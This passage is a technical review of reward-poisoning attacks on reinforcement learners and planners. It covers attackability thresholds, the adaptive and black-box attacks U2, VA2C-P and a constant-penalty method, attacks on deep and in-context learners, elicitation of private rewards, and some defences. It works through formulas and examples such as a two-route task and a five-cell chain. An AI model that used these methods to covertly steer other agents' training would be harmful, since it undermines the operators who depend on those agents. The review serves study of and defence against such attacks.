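Huang and Zhu studied Q-learning under what they call stealthy attacks, in which the falsified cost of an action in a given state is the same every time. They prove that if the falsified costs are bounded, Q-learning converges to the values that an exact planner would compute from those costs. In the long run, the learner is therefore just as easy to mislead as the planner. Because the falsified costs are consistent, a check for contradictory signals will not detect the attack, but comparing the signals with an independent measurement can.

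They also show that the learned values change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the costs, so no falsification within a "robust region" around the true costs produces the target policy.

*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses this idea to derive thresholds for Δ. An extra reward of Δ on every step forever is worth Δ/(1 − γ). The Q-learner's estimates therefore end up within Δ/(1 − γ) of the true action values, however the adversary varies its changes over time. The adversary can at most raise one action's estimate and lower another's by this amount, so it cannot reverse a preference between two actions whose true values differ by more than 2Δ/(1 − γ).

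Zhang and colleagues derive three thresholds from the gaps in the original action values, and a fourth from a particular attack. The table gives their values for the two-route example and for the chain on which they ran most of their tests. The chain has five cells, with the goal at the right-hand end. Each move gives a reward of −0.1, the goal gives a reward of 1, and γ is 0.9. The adversary wants the agent to walk left into the wall from the leftmost cell and still go right from every other cell.

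| Threshold for Δ | Formula | Two routes | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Δ1: below it, the agent learns the true optimal policy | (1 − γ)/2 × smallest gap between the best and second-best actions in any state | 0.04 | 0.0069 |
| Δ2: below it, the adversary cannot enforce the target policy | (1 − γ)/2 × largest gap the adversary must reverse | 0.04 | 0.0069 |
| Δ3: above it, a fixed change to the rewards succeeds | (1 + γ)/2 × largest gap the adversary must reverse | 0.76 | 0.132 |
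| Δ4: above it, an attack that reacts to the learner never hits the limit | Found by simulation | – | 1 |

Little is known about much of the range between Δ2 and Δ3. When the target policy specifies a single action in each state, Δ3 is (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) times Δ2, which is 19 times for a discount factor of 0.9 and 199 times for 0.99. In the two-route example, lowering the reward on each leg by Δ and raising the short route's reward by Δ narrows the gap by 2.9Δ. The gap is 0.8, so the exact threshold is 0.8/2.9, or about 0.28, which is seven times Δ2 and a little over a third of Δ3. On the chain, attacks also succeeded with Δ at 0.1, below the Δ3 of 0.132. Zhang and colleagues point out that an optimization problem from Huang and Zhu's work gives the exact threshold for fixed changes, but the threshold has no simple formula.

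Zhang and colleagues suggest that designers should choose rewards with large gaps between good and bad actions. This helps against an adversary who can change rewards only by a fixed amount. If the adversary can instead change each reward by up to some percentage, multiplying all the rewards by ten widens every gap without making the agent any safer.

### What the adversary gains from watching the learner

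Zhang and colleagues also let the adversary see the Q-learner's estimates at every step. An adaptive attack uses these estimates to choose each reward change, while a non-adaptive attack, such as the penalty formula, depends only on what the agent just did and where it ended up. Zhang and colleagues count the steps on which the learner's estimates disagree with the target policy.

The chain shows why a non-adaptive attack can be slow. The adversary cannot teach the agent to walk into the left-hand wall until the agent gets there. An agent that already prefers to go right, and picks a random action on 10 per cent of steps, moves left with a probability of 0.05, so each extra cell multiplies the expected time to reach the wall by about 19. In general, Zhang and colleagues bound the time their non-adaptive attack takes by the fifth power of the time the agent needs to try every action in every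 state. The time needed to try them all can grow exponentially with the number of states.

Their Fast Adaptive Attack leads the agent to where the lesson is:

1. It ranks the target states, meaning those where the adversary cares about the action, by their distance from the start, with the farthest first.
2. It changes the rewards so that the learner comes to prefer actions that lead to the first target state.
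3. In that state, it makes each reward change just large enough to move the action the agent has taken above its rivals, if it is a target action, or below the target action, if it is not.
4. It moves on to the next target state and preserves what it has already taught.

The order matters because if the adversary first taught the agent to go right from the second cell, the agent would no longer walk to the leftmost cell. In grid worlds, the cost of this attack is at most proportional to e^k × |S|² × |A|, where k is the number of target states, |S| the number of states and |A| the number of actions. This is polynomial in |S| only if k grows no faster than the logarithm of |S|, so the result covers an adversary who cares about a few critical states but not one who wants to dictate a whole policy.

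On the five-cell chain, the non-adaptive attack with Δ = 0.2 took an average of 9,430 steps out of 100,000 to impose the target policy. The adaptive attack with Δ = 1 took 30, and a version refined by a deep reinforcement learning algorithm took 13. The difference in Δ explains little of this gap, because a larger limit improved the non-adaptive attacks only slightly. With Δ at 0.1, however, the adaptive attacks were no better than the non-adaptive ones, so knowing the learner's estimates helped only an adversary who could make large changes.

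Zhang and colleagues then varied the length of the chain from 3 to 12 states, with Δ = 2. The cost of the best non-adaptive attack they found grew exponentially, while that of the adaptive attacks grew linearly. They describe this as the difference between polynomial and exponential time, but there is no proof that non-adaptive attacks are slow in general. The evidence for exponential time is an upper bound, the analysis of the chain and these experiments. The chain is also close to a worst case, since the agent has to move against its own preference to reach the one state that matters. The difference between adaptive and non-adaptive attacks disappears against an exact planner, because a planner takes account of every state without having to visit it.

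### When rewards share features

The penalty formula relies on the adversary being able to lower the reward for one action without affecting any other. In a large environment, a learner cannot treat every state separately, so it describes states and actions by features and generalizes from one to another. A change to one reward therefore also affects its estimates for similar actions.

*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) analyses this for linear MDPs. In a linear MDP, d numerical features φ(s, a) describe each action in each state. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, with a weight vector θ for each step of an episode, and the transition probabilities are also linear in the features. The paper defines an MDP as attackable if, against any no-regret learner, some attack can make the learner follow the target policy in all but a vanishing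 share of T episodes as T grows, while the total of all reward changes is also a vanishing fraction of T.

They test for this with a convex program, a type of optimization problem that standard software solves reliably. It looks for new reward weights that make a gap ε as large as possible, subject to three conditions:

- In every state the target policy visits, the target action is worth at least ε more than any other action.
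- In those states, the reward for the target action stays the same, so the adversary pays nothing when the agent complies.
- The vector of weights for each step has a length of at most √d. The definition of a linear MDP already sets this limit for the true rewards, and it keeps the poisoned ones from becoming extreme.

Their theorem is that the MDP is attackable if and only if the largest possible ε is positive.

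A single-step task shows how an attack can be impossible. Suppose there is one feature, with a value of 0.5 for the target action and 1 for the other action, and the true weight is 1, so the rewards are 0.5 and 1. Keeping the target action's reward at 0.5 fixes the weight at 1, so the other action still has the higher reward and the largest ε is −0.5. If each action had its own feature, the adversary could lower the other action's reward separately and the attack would succeed.

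### How far the "if and only if" reaches

When ε is positive, the attack works on every no-regret learner. The adversary reports rewards based on the new weights whenever the learner departs from the target policy, and the true rewards otherwise. The learner therefore observes a consistent MDP in which the target policy is best. The share of episodes in which it departs from that policy tends to zero, and so does the average change the adversary makes to the rewards per episode.

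The impossibility result is narrower because it concerns a single learner. An MDP is attackable only if an attack can succeed against every no-regret learner, so one learner that resists is enough to show that the MDP is not attackable. The proof uses LSVI-UCB, a standard algorithm that fits action values to the features by least squares and adds a bonus for uncertainty. If an attack could succeed against LSVI-UCB with little total change to the rewards, the algorithm's estimates would yield weights that satisfy the program with ε ≥ 0, which is impossible when the maximum ε is negative.

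Other learners may still be vulnerable. In the single-step task, suppose a no-regret learner ignores the feature and keeps a separate average for each action. The adversary can report a reward of 0 whenever the learner tries the rival. The learner soon stops trying it, so the total change to the rewards is small. An exact planner that reads its rewards from a table is just as easy to mislead. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues describe such MDPs as "intrinsically robust", but the robustness also depends on how the learner represents the environment.

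When the largest ε is exactly zero, the argument rules out only attacks of the kind the program describes, which leave the rewards for target actions unchanged. The proof does not exclude attacks that add a small bonus to the target actions and shrink it over time.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also consider limiting each reward change to Δ instead of limiting the weights. They give the largest gap as 2(Δ − Δ3)/(1 + γ), which would make Δ3 the exact boundary between success and failure. The fixed attack by Zhang and colleagues achieves this gap, but other attacks can achieve a larger one. In the two-route example, lowering the rewards on both legs and leaving the short route unchanged works for any Δ above 0.42, while Δ3 is 0.76.

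### Tests on simulated robots

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested the program on three standard control tasks. The adversary's goal was to make a two-legged robot (Half-Cheetah) run backwards, a car climb the wrong hill and a pendulum stay at 90 degrees instead of upright. None of these tasks is a linear MDP, so they first trained a neural network to find features that make each one approximately linear. Because training is random, the same task could turn out vulnerable on one run and robust on another. They collected 100 vulnerable and 100 robust versions of each task and ran attacks for up to 20,000 episodes.

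They judged the result by two measures: whether the adversary's spending tapered off, and whether the victim's behaviour matched the target policy.

| Task | Predicted vulnerable: spending tapered off | Predicted vulnerable: target behaviour | Predicted robust: spending did not taper off | Predicted robust: no target behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| Mountain Car | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
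| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

The predictions were good, but most of the errors underestimated the risk of attack. By the behaviour measure, attacks succeeded in 7 to 12 per cent of the versions predicted to be robust, and failed in at most 3 per cent of those predicted to be vulnerable. The plots of the attacks' progress on Half-Cheetah are for LSVI-UCB, the same learner as in the impossibility proof, so they give little idea of how other learners would fare. The same task can be labelled robust with one set of learned features and vulnerable with another, so a "robust" label applies only to a particular set. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues acknowledge that it may not hold for the original task.

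### The same attack without the model

The program needs the features, transitions and reward weights. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also describe a two-stage black-box attack for an adversary who knows the features but must estimate the rest. In the first stage, the adversary changes the rewards for both target and rival actions to make the target policy look best, while estimating how each action affects what comes next. This requires larger changes to the rewards than the white-box attack, but it produces a long record of the agent following the target policy. In the second stage, the adversary uses this record to estimate how much better the rival actions are, and penalizes only the rival actions. It also temporarily corrects the target actions' rewards, because the first stage has distorted the learner's estimates of them.

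If the first stage lasts about √T episodes, the total cost grows no faster than roughly T^(3/4), so as a fraction of T, it still approaches zero as T grows. This guarantee requires, among other conditions, that the learner be of the UCRL type and that the adversary have a set of states, including the start state, that the agent cannot leave by any action the adversary has allowed for.

The guarantee is also of little use for training runs of realistic length. For 20,000 episodes, T^(3/4) is about 1,700, but the bound multiplies this by d^(3/2) × H^(5/2), where d is the number of features and H is the number of steps in an episode, and by a further factor. With ten features and ten steps, the bound is about 17 million before the further factor is applied, although changing every reward by the maximum of 1 would total only 200,000.

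If either stage fails, the algorithm returns "non-attackable". Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues caution that this result means only that their construction did not work with the available data. A different attack, or the same one with a different set of states, might still succeed.

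## Attacking without knowing the environment

An adversary that can overwrite every reward does not need to know anything about the environment. If it sets the reward to 0 for every action in the target policy and to −1 for every other action, the target policy earns 0 and any departure from it earns less. An exact planner then adopts the target policy, whatever the transitions and true rewards are.

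Against a learner, however, the adversary would have to keep falsifying rewards forever. The penalty formula avoids this, but using it requires knowing the transitions and the true rewards. An adversary without this knowledge can still attack, but will find it harder to do so while falsifying few rewards.

In 2021, Rakhsha and colleagues proved that an adversary with no initial knowledge of the environment or the learning algorithm can still bring its average penalty close to zero if it can attack enough learners. The support for their attack, U2, is entirely theoretical. In their setting, L learners act one after another in the same environment for T steps each, as when many users' personal assistants learn similar tasks. The adversary sees each state, action and true reward, and replaces the reward before the learner receives it. Its penalty at each step is the size of the change it makes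 to the reward, plus λ if the learner departs from the target policy.

### Making the learners explore

U2 uses the early learners only to gather information. It replaces each of their rewards with the result of a fair coin toss, 1 or 0. No action is then better than any other, but the learners do not know that the rewards are random. A competent learner has to keep trying every action in every state, because an action it has tried only a few times might be slightly better than the rest.

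The proof compares three environments. In the first, all rewards are coin tosses. The other two differ from it only in the average reward for one action in one state, which is slightly higher in one and slightly lower in the other. Every near-optimal policy takes this action when its reward is higher, and none does when it is lower. A learner that rarely tried the action would see almost the same data in all three environments and choose the same policy, which would be wrong in one of the altered ones. Rakhsha and colleagues assume that the learner reliably gets within some shortfall α of the best policy, so it must try the action often enough to tell the difference. The guaranteed number of tries is proportional to 1/α², so better learners give the adversary more information.

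The coin tosses are neutral only if the agent's choices do not affect how many rewards it collects. In the two-route example, an average reward of 0.5 per step makes the short route worth 0.5 and the long route worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95, because the long route has two steps. A no-regret learner would soon favour the long route and rarely try the short one. Tosses worth plus or minus 0.5 would avoid this by making every route worth zero on average.

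### One penalty for all plausible environments

After each learner finishes, the adversary counts the number of times, N, that it has seen each action in each state. It uses those observations to calculate the average true reward and the frequency of each next state. The true reward should lie within u/√N of the average, and the true next-state probabilities should differ from the observed frequencies by at most w/√N in total. The constants u and w are large enough for all these bounds to hold at once with high probability. The confidence set consists of every MDP that satisfies the bounds.

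The fully informed adversary's penalty was Q(s, a) − V(s) + ε/μ(s), or zero if that is negative. U2 replaces each quantity with its least favourable plausible value:

penalty(s, a) = max(0, Q_high(s, a) − V_low(s) + ε/μ_low(s)).

Across the MDPs in the confidence set, Q_high is the rival action's highest value, V_low is the target policy's lowest value, and μ_low is the lowest occupancy of s under the neighbouring policy that takes action a in s. A penalty larger than the informed one still makes the target policy best by the required margin, so this penalty works for every MDP in the set. It may be larger than any MDP in the set requires, because the highest Q and the lowest V can come from different MDPs.

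Robust policy evaluation calculates these extremes. It works like value iteration, but it follows a given policy instead of choosing the best action, and each sweep uses the worst plausible reward and the worst plausible next-state probabilities p:

v_new(s) = min r + γ × min over p of E[ v(s′) ].

The adversary finds the worst probabilities by shifting as much probability as the error range allows from the best next states to the worst. Suppose an action led to a state worth 10 in 90 per cent of observations and to a state worth 0 in the rest, and the two frequencies may be wrong by 0.2 in total. In the worst case, the adversary shifts 0.1 from the good state to the bad one, so the average next value is 8 instead of 9.

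Replacing each minimum with a maximum gives the highest plausible values. To compute μ_low for a state, the adversary gives that state a reward of 1 and every other state 0, so the value multiplied by 1 − γ is the policy's occupancy of that state. This takes a separate calculation for each action in each state.

### What ignorance costs in the two-route example

With full information, the adversary knows that the short route pays 1 and the second leg of the long route pays 2, so it lowers the first leg's reward by 0.9. Suppose it knows only that the short route pays between 0.8 and 1.2, and the second leg between 1.5 and 2.5. The hardest case for it is a short route that pays 0.8 and a second leg that pays 2.5. The safe penalty is therefore

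0.9 × 2.5 − 0.8 + 0.1 = 1.55.

An adversary that doesn't know the environment has to change the rewards by 0.65 more than one that does, of which 0.45 comes from the second leg and 0.2 from the short route. Overwriting all three rewards with 0 and −1 would change them by a total of 4.

An adversary might prefer to guess the rewards it doesn't know. If it knows that the short route's reward is 1 and guesses that the second leg's reward is 1.5, it sets a penalty of 1.35 − 1 + 0.1 = 0.45. After this penalty, the long route is still worth 1.35, more than the short route's 1, so the agent takes it and the attack fails. The table shows how often different penalties would work if every combination of rewards within the ranges were equally likely.

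| Penalty on the first leg | Long route's value in the true environment | Agent's choice in the true environment | Share of plausible environments where the penalty works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 1.35 | Long route | 12.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | Short route | 61% |
| 1.2 | 0.6 | Short route | 91% |
| 1.55 | 0.25 | Short route | 100% |

An adversary that accepted a 9 per cent risk of failure could avoid more than half of the extra 0.65. U2 does not accept this risk, because its penalty has to work for the whole confidence set. It reduces the penalty by gathering data instead, but the error ranges shrink only with the square root of the number of observations, so cutting the extra penalty to a tenth takes a hundred times as many observations.

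### The bound on the total cost

U2 explores until it can guarantee that no penalty exceeds the fully informed one by more than m, an allowance that the adversary chooses. It then applies the same penalties to all remaining learners. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 4p, the average cost per step is at most

(k₀/L) × (largest reward + noise allowance + 1 + λ) + (D/T) × (largest informed penalty + m + λ).

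The exploration cost comes from the learners that receive coin tosses as rewards, at most k₀ of the L learners. The bracket limits how much the attack can change their reward at each step. Replacing a reward with 0 or 1 changes it by at most the size of the reward plus 1, and the noise allowance covers unusually large random rewards. Because k₀ grows only with the logarithm of L, the exploration cost vanishes as the number of learners grows. Longer training cannot remove it, because k₀ is always at least 8 × ln(1/p), which is about 37 learners for p = 0.01.

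The rest of the cost comes from the attack phase. D is the largest number of steps on which a learner departs from the target policy, and the adversary incurs a cost only on those steps. For a no-regret learner, D/T goes to zero as T grows, but adding learners does not reduce it. The average cost therefore approaches zero only with both many learners and long training runs. A smaller m lowers the cost of each departure but lengthens the exploration, since the number of observations required grows with 1/m².

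The constants are very large. Suppose an environment has four states, two actions, rewards that span a range of 1, a noise level of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, and that there are 1,000 learners, with p = 0.01 and m = 0.1. The stopping rule then requires at least 1.8 billion observations of every action in every state. Raising the discount factor to 0.99 would multiply this number by about 10,000. These figures come from worst-case error bounds, so a less cautious adversary could probably manage with far fewer observations.

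### What carries over to a planner

An exact planner already has a model of the environment, so random rewards do not make it explore. If every action has the same average reward, the planner picks one of the tied policies, and the attacker sees only what happens under that policy.

However, an adversary that can set the planner's reward for one task after another can do better than coin tosses by giving a reward of 1 to the action it wants to observe and 0 to everything else. The planner then plans a route to that action and follows it, which shows the adversary the transitions along the way. This works only if the planner makes a new plan for each task and the adversary can observe the results.

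If the planner plans only once, the adversary has to rely on earlier observations. Rakhsha and colleagues show that U2's penalty also works with data collected by watching other agents, provided the data include every action in every state. Competent agents do not supply such data. In the two-route example, they always take the long route, so the adversary learns that the second leg's reward is 2 but still knows only that the short route's reward is between 0.8 and 1.2. This lowers the safe penalty from 1.55 to 1.8 − 0.8 + 0.1 = 1.1. The remaining excess penalty comes from uncertainty about the target policy, which no agent follows before the attack.

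Like the penalty formula, U2 assumes that every policy has some chance of visiting every state. Many planning problems violate this assumption because their moves always succeed and a plan passes through few states. If the warehouse cart takes the ramp, the hall's occupancy is zero, so ε/μ_low is infinite. The adversary can ignore the hall and penalize only the corridor, but it must then account for the best route the cart could take from the hall, not just the route the target policy would take.

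The adversary must also see the true rewards. Someone who can edit a planner's reward function can usually read it too, but the attacker who fakes a drone's GPS signal cannot. Finally, U2 requires that the adversary be able to change rewards by any amount. If the adversary in the two-route example could lower the first leg's reward by at most 1.2, it would succeed with full information but could not be sure of success knowing only the ranges.

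The attack phase itself works well against a planner. Once a large enough penalty is in place, an exact planner never departs from the target policy, so the adversary doesn't have to penalize a long series of mistakes.

### Attacking a single learner

U2 cannot work on a single learner, because it would use up that learner on exploration. The attack in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by estimating only the rewards, not the transitions, while the attack is under way. When the learner takes an action other than the target, the adversary reports a reward so low that the target action would be better even if it led to the worst possible future and the other action led to the best.

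If a learner's total shortfall grows with √T, the total cost of this attack also grows roughly with √T, so the average cost approaches zero as T grows, even with just one learner. The attack makes the target action look better in each state separately, so it does not depend on how often the learner visits a state. But the individual changes to rewards can be very large. In an episode of 100 steps with rewards between −1 and 1, the reported reward for a rival action on the first step is about 198 below the target action's reward.

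Such changes are impossible if reported rewards must stay between 0 and 1. Rangi and colleagues give an example with two states and two steps, in which the agent can stay or switch on each step. Staying gives a reward of 0.25 in the first state and 0.6 in the second, and switching gives 1. The adversary wants the agent always to stay. Starting from the first state, staying twice gives a total of 0.5. Switching and then staying gives at least 0.6, even if the adversary reports 0 for the switch. The attack therefore fails, even with full information. The convex program by Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues gives the same result, with a largest gap of −0.1.

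The example requires the adversary to leave the rewards for target actions unchanged. If it could instead report 1 for every stay and 0 for every switch, the agent would always stay, but the adversary would have to falsify rewards forever. Rangi and colleagues solve this by letting the adversary override actions too. Whenever the agent chooses a rival action, the adversary carries out the target action instead and reports a reward of 0. This requires no knowledge of the environment, and the cost again grows roughly with √T.

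### Attacks on deep learners

Counting visits to every state is impossible when a learner uses a neural network to handle images or continuous movements. *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (Sun, Huo and Huang, 2020) presents an attack on such learners called VA2C-P. It targets policy-gradient methods, which repeatedly collect a batch of experience and adjust the network to make successful actions more likely. The adversary intercepts each batch before the update and can alter its rewards, states or actions. It can poison only a fixed number of batches and change each by a limited amount.

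VA2C-P handles each batch in three steps:

1. The adversary trains its own value network, called an adversarial critic, on the unaltered data. The critic estimates what the learner's policy really earns, including delayed rewards.
2. It uses the critic to find the most damaging change to the batch, then predicts the learner's next policy with and without this change.
3. It poisons the batch only if the predicted difference is large compared with those for earlier batches, given how much of its budget remains.

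The adversary plans only one update ahead because it cannot predict the data the learner will collect later. The method is not guaranteed to succeed.

Sun and colleagues tested VA2C-P on four learning algorithms and five simulated control tasks. It reduced the learners' rewards more than random poisoning did, and in almost all cases more than a version that used the critic but chose the batches at random. Random poisoning sometimes helped the learner. In two of the tasks, the adversary also taught learners to keep moving to the right.

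Sun and colleagues call an adversary "white-box" if it knows the victim's network but not the environment. Their black-box adversary can't see the network, so it trains an imitation of it on the same data. This adversary still has to know which learning algorithm the victim uses, and it did less damage than the white-box version.

*Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Singh, 2023) removes that requirement with a much simpler method, in which the adversary needs only the target policy and estimates nothing. The adversary subtracts a constant Δ from the reward whenever the learner departs from the target action. If actions are continuous, the penalty is proportional to the distance from the target action.

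The learners trained on Mountain Car for 240,000 steps and on Half-Cheetah for 600,000. With a large enough Δ, they took actions close to the target actions for most of the training. When Δ was too small, their actions were in some cases about as far from the target as without an attack, just as the penalty of 0.45 fails in the two-route example. A larger Δ did not always raise the total cost, because it also made the learner depart from the target less often.

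Xu and Singh also tested an adversary that had to stop once it had used up a fixed budget. Unless the budget was too small, the learner mostly kept to the target actions afterwards, because it rarely tried the alternatives and was slow to discover their true rewards. A version that also rewarded target actions used up its budget early, and the learner recovered more easily.

The right size for Δ depends on the environment. Against a learner, the adversary can start with a small penalty and increase it after seeing the result, but it gets only one attempt against a planner that plans once.

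Li and Zhang (2024), in *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments*, make up for not knowing the transitions by estimating gradients from samples. They treat the choice of poisoned rewards and transitions as an optimization problem and use these gradients to improve the attack step by step.

### The attack as an MDP of its own

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows that the adversary's task is itself an MDP, called a meta-MDP. On each step, the adversary can change the environment's state, the victim's observation, the victim's action and the reward. The meta-MDP's state records what has happened so far in the current step, and its actions are the changes the adversary can make without arousing suspicion. The adversary's reward can be minus the victim's reward if it wants to do harm, or 1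 for every target action if it wants to impose a policy.

An adversary that knows the environment and the victim's policy can solve the meta-MDP with any planning algorithm. Without this knowledge, it can use a standard learning algorithm to improve its attack by trial and error. If the environment has finitely many possible rewards, the number of interactions the adversary needs is polynomial in the size of the environment and of the victim's policy. Unlike U2, this approach does not require estimating the transitions first.

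This result applies to a victim whose policy is fixed during the attack. Because the policy is fixed, changing only the rewards does not affect what the victim does. The same is true of a planner that has finished planning.

McMahan and colleagues extend the method to victims that respond to past events by including the history in the meta-MDP's state. The size of the meta-MDP is polynomial in the size of a table listing the victim's response to every possible history, so the guarantee is of little use against a learner that remembers a long history. For example, four states, two actions and two possible rewards give 16 possibilities per step and about 1.1 trillion histories of ten steps.

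Some recent agents learn "in context", adapting to the recent steps and rewards recorded in their input while their networks stay fixed. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) models an adversary that corrupts a fixed fraction of such an agent's rewards. An adaptive version uses the agent's past interactions to choose each false reward. The adversary sees the true reward and tries only to reduce the agent's total reward, so it does not need a target policy.

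McMahan and colleagues model defence as a Stackelberg game, in which the victim commits to a policy and the adversary responds with its best attack. The optimal defence is the policy that does best against that response. Finding even an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard if the adversary can alter the victim's observations, because the victim then has to act on unreliable information.

Without such alterations, and with a finite number of steps, the victim can compute its defence in polynomial time by working backwards from the last step. For each state and action, it calculates the adversary's best response, then chooses the action with the highest payoff given that response. But this payoff is the reward the victim receives after any tampering, so against reward attacks the defence protects the reported reward, not performance on the original task.

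McMahan and colleagues illustrate the method on a 10 × 10 grid with lava. The victim has 20 steps, earns 1 for each step at the goal and loses 20 each time it enters lava. Without an attack, its best policy earns 3. The adversary can intervene in two corners of the grid. Attacks there reduced the total to −100 when they falsified observations, to 0 when they changed the victim's position, and to −160 when they changed its actions. The defended policy went between the two corners and still earned 3. The victim knew where attacks were possible, and the grid happened to have a safe route of the same length. The tests did not include reward attacks.

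### Learning and steering at the same time

U2 explores first and attacks afterwards. *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (Widmer, Huang and He, 2025) combines exploration and steering for a benevolent "mediator" that pays agents to change their behaviour, without knowing the transitions or how much the agents value each action. The setting is mean-field games, which model populations so large that each agent responds to the crowd's average behaviour.

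An attacker that does not know the transitions can still steer the population to any given policy. It observes how often the agents take each action in each state and bases its payments on the difference between these frequencies and the target policy's. As long as the agents have low regret over every stretch of time, this difference shrinks, whatever the transitions are.

The mediator needs the transitions only to decide which policy to aim for. Like U2, it keeps a confidence set of plausible environments. It steers the agents towards the policy that would be best for it in the most favourable of these environments. If that policy turns out not to be good, the mediator learns from the agents' behaviour where its model was wrong. It reconsiders the target only when the number of observations of some state-action pair has doubled, so the agents have time to adapt.

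To prevent the agents' own preferences from interfering, the mediator tops up each action's reward to the same maximum. It uses low estimates of what the agents already receive, so it pays more for actions it is unsure about. Over T rounds with standard learners, its shortfall from the best outcome and its payments beyond the top-ups both grow at a rate of about T^(3/4), so their averages per round approach zero.

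The mediator may have to pay the top-ups indefinitely. If a target action gives the agents 1 and the maximum is 2, the mediator has to keep paying 1. An adversary can instead penalize rival actions, and those penalties no longer apply once the agents comply, but the mediator cannot do this because its payments cannot be negative. Widmer and colleagues acknowledge that there may be a cheaper way to offset the agents' preferences. Their method also requires noisy samples of the rewards the agents already receive, which a mediator cannot obtain if those rewards are private.

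## Learning the agent's reward by offering incentives

An adversary that cannot observe an agent's private reward can still learn about it from the agent's choices. If a child will skip the park for an hour of television but not for half an hour, the parents know roughly how much the child values the park. Several methods use such responses to steer an agent when the adversary knows the environment but not the agent's reward.

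### Halving a preference gap

Suppose an agent chooses between A and B in every round. It prefers A, and the adversary wants it to choose B. The adversary knows only that the agent's preference gap, the amount by which it values A more than B, is between 0 and 8. In each round the adversary offers a payment for B, and the agent chooses B if the payment exceeds the gap. An offer at the midpoint of the remaining range halves that range, whichever option the agent chooses. The table shows the first five offers if the true gap is 5.3.

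| Offer for B | Agent's choice | Remaining range for the gap | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | 4 to 8 | 4 |
| 6 | B | 4 to 6 | 2 |
| 5 | A | 5 to 6 | 1 |
| 5.5 | B | 5 to 5.5 | 0.5 |
| 5.25 | A | 5.25 to 5.5 | 0.25 |

Five yes-or-no answers reduce the width of the range from 8 to 8/2⁵ = 0.25. The adversary can now offer 5.5 in every round, at most 0.25 more than necessary. Without the search, it would have had to offer slightly more than 8 to be safe. Ten more offers would make the range about a thousand times narrower. U2's error ranges shrink far more slowly because, unlike these answers, its observations of the environment are noisy.

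The search can also show that the adversary cannot offer a large enough incentive to induce the target. An adversary that could offer at most 5 would try 4 and then 5, and the second refusal would prove that 5 was not enough to induce B.

This assumes that the agent has the same gap in every round and responds only to the current offer. If it refused 6 by mistake, or in the hope of a better offer, the adversary would then search between 6 and 8 and never find the true gap.

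### From one gap to a whole policy

A planner's policy depends on many such gaps, one for each alternative action in each state. *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008) extends the search to this case. The adversary knows the states, actions, transitions and discount factor, and it sees the agent's entire policy after each offer. The agent receives a reward R(s) for each state s, and the adversary can add an incentive Δ(s) under two constraints:

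- Δ(s) ≥ 0 in every state, so the adversary can pay the agent but not punish it.
- Under the target policy, the expected discounted total of the payments is at most a budget D.

When the agent follows a policy π, the adversary can infer that π is optimal for the agent's reward. No other action a can then lead to better next states on average than the policy's own action:

E[ V^π(s′) after π(s) ] ≥ E[ V^π(s′) after a ].

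The immediate reward cancels because it depends only on the state. For a fixed policy, V^π is a linear function of the rewards, so each of these conditions is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. Together they define a convex region that contains the agent's true reward function.

In the two-route example, suppose the adversary does not know the agent's reward x for the short route or its reward y for the second leg of the long route. The agent takes the long route, so 0.9y ≥ x. If it still takes the long route when the adversary offers 0.5 for the short route, then 0.9y ≥ x + 0.5. The adversary cannot learn x and y separately from such offers, but it needs only the gap between 0.9y and x.

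Zhang and Parkes call their method active indirect elicitation. It works as follows:

1. The adversary writes down the inequalities implied by the agent's policy without incentives.
2. It guesses a reward function that satisfies all the inequalities so far, and finds an affordable incentive that would make the target policy optimal for that reward by a margin of at least ε. If no such pair exists, it stops and reports failure.
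3. It offers the incentive. If the agent adopts the target policy, the search is over.
4. Otherwise, it adds the inequalities implied by the agent's new policy, which must be optimal for the true reward plus the incentive, and returns to step 2.

Standard software can carry out step 2 quickly because every condition is linear. The method stops as soon as the agent complies, even if the adversary is offering more than it needs to. In the one-choice example, it would stop at the second offer, with an incentive of 6 when the gap is only 5.3.

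An adversary that can only reward states can fail however large its budget is. Suppose there are two states, and in each the agent can stay or move to the other. If the target policy is to stay in both, each state must be at least as valuable as the other. The two are then equally valuable, so the agent is indifferent between staying and moving, and no incentive on states can produce a positive margin. The adversary can avoid this problem if it can reward actions instead.

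### Why the search ends

A failed guess is always wrong, because an agent with the guessed reward would have adopted the target policy. The failure also rules out every similar reward function. Suppose an agent's reward differs from the guess by at most δ in each state. Its values then differ by at most δ/(1 − γ), and the gap between any two actions by at most 2γδ/(1 − γ). If

δ = ε(1 − γ)/(2γ),

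this change is no larger than the margin ε, so the target policy would still have been optimal. Each failed guess therefore eliminates a small cube of reward functions around it. Since the rewards are bounded, only a finite number of guesses can fail.

That number can be very large. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, δ is about 0.00056. If each state's reward is between 0 and 1, about 1,800 cubes of side δ fit along each dimension, and there is one dimension for each state.

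The adversary can do much better by guessing the centroid, or centre of mass, of the remaining region. Any flat cut through the centroid of a convex region leaves at least 1/e of the volume, or about 37 per cent, on each side. A failed guess at the centroid therefore eliminates at least 37 per cent of the remaining possibilities. In the one-choice example, the centroid is the midpoint and a refusal eliminates half. The maximum number of rounds is now

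|S| × log(R_max/δ) / log(1.58),

where |S| is the number of states and R_max is the largest possible reward. With the same numbers, this is about 16 rounds per state, or 1,600 for 100 states.

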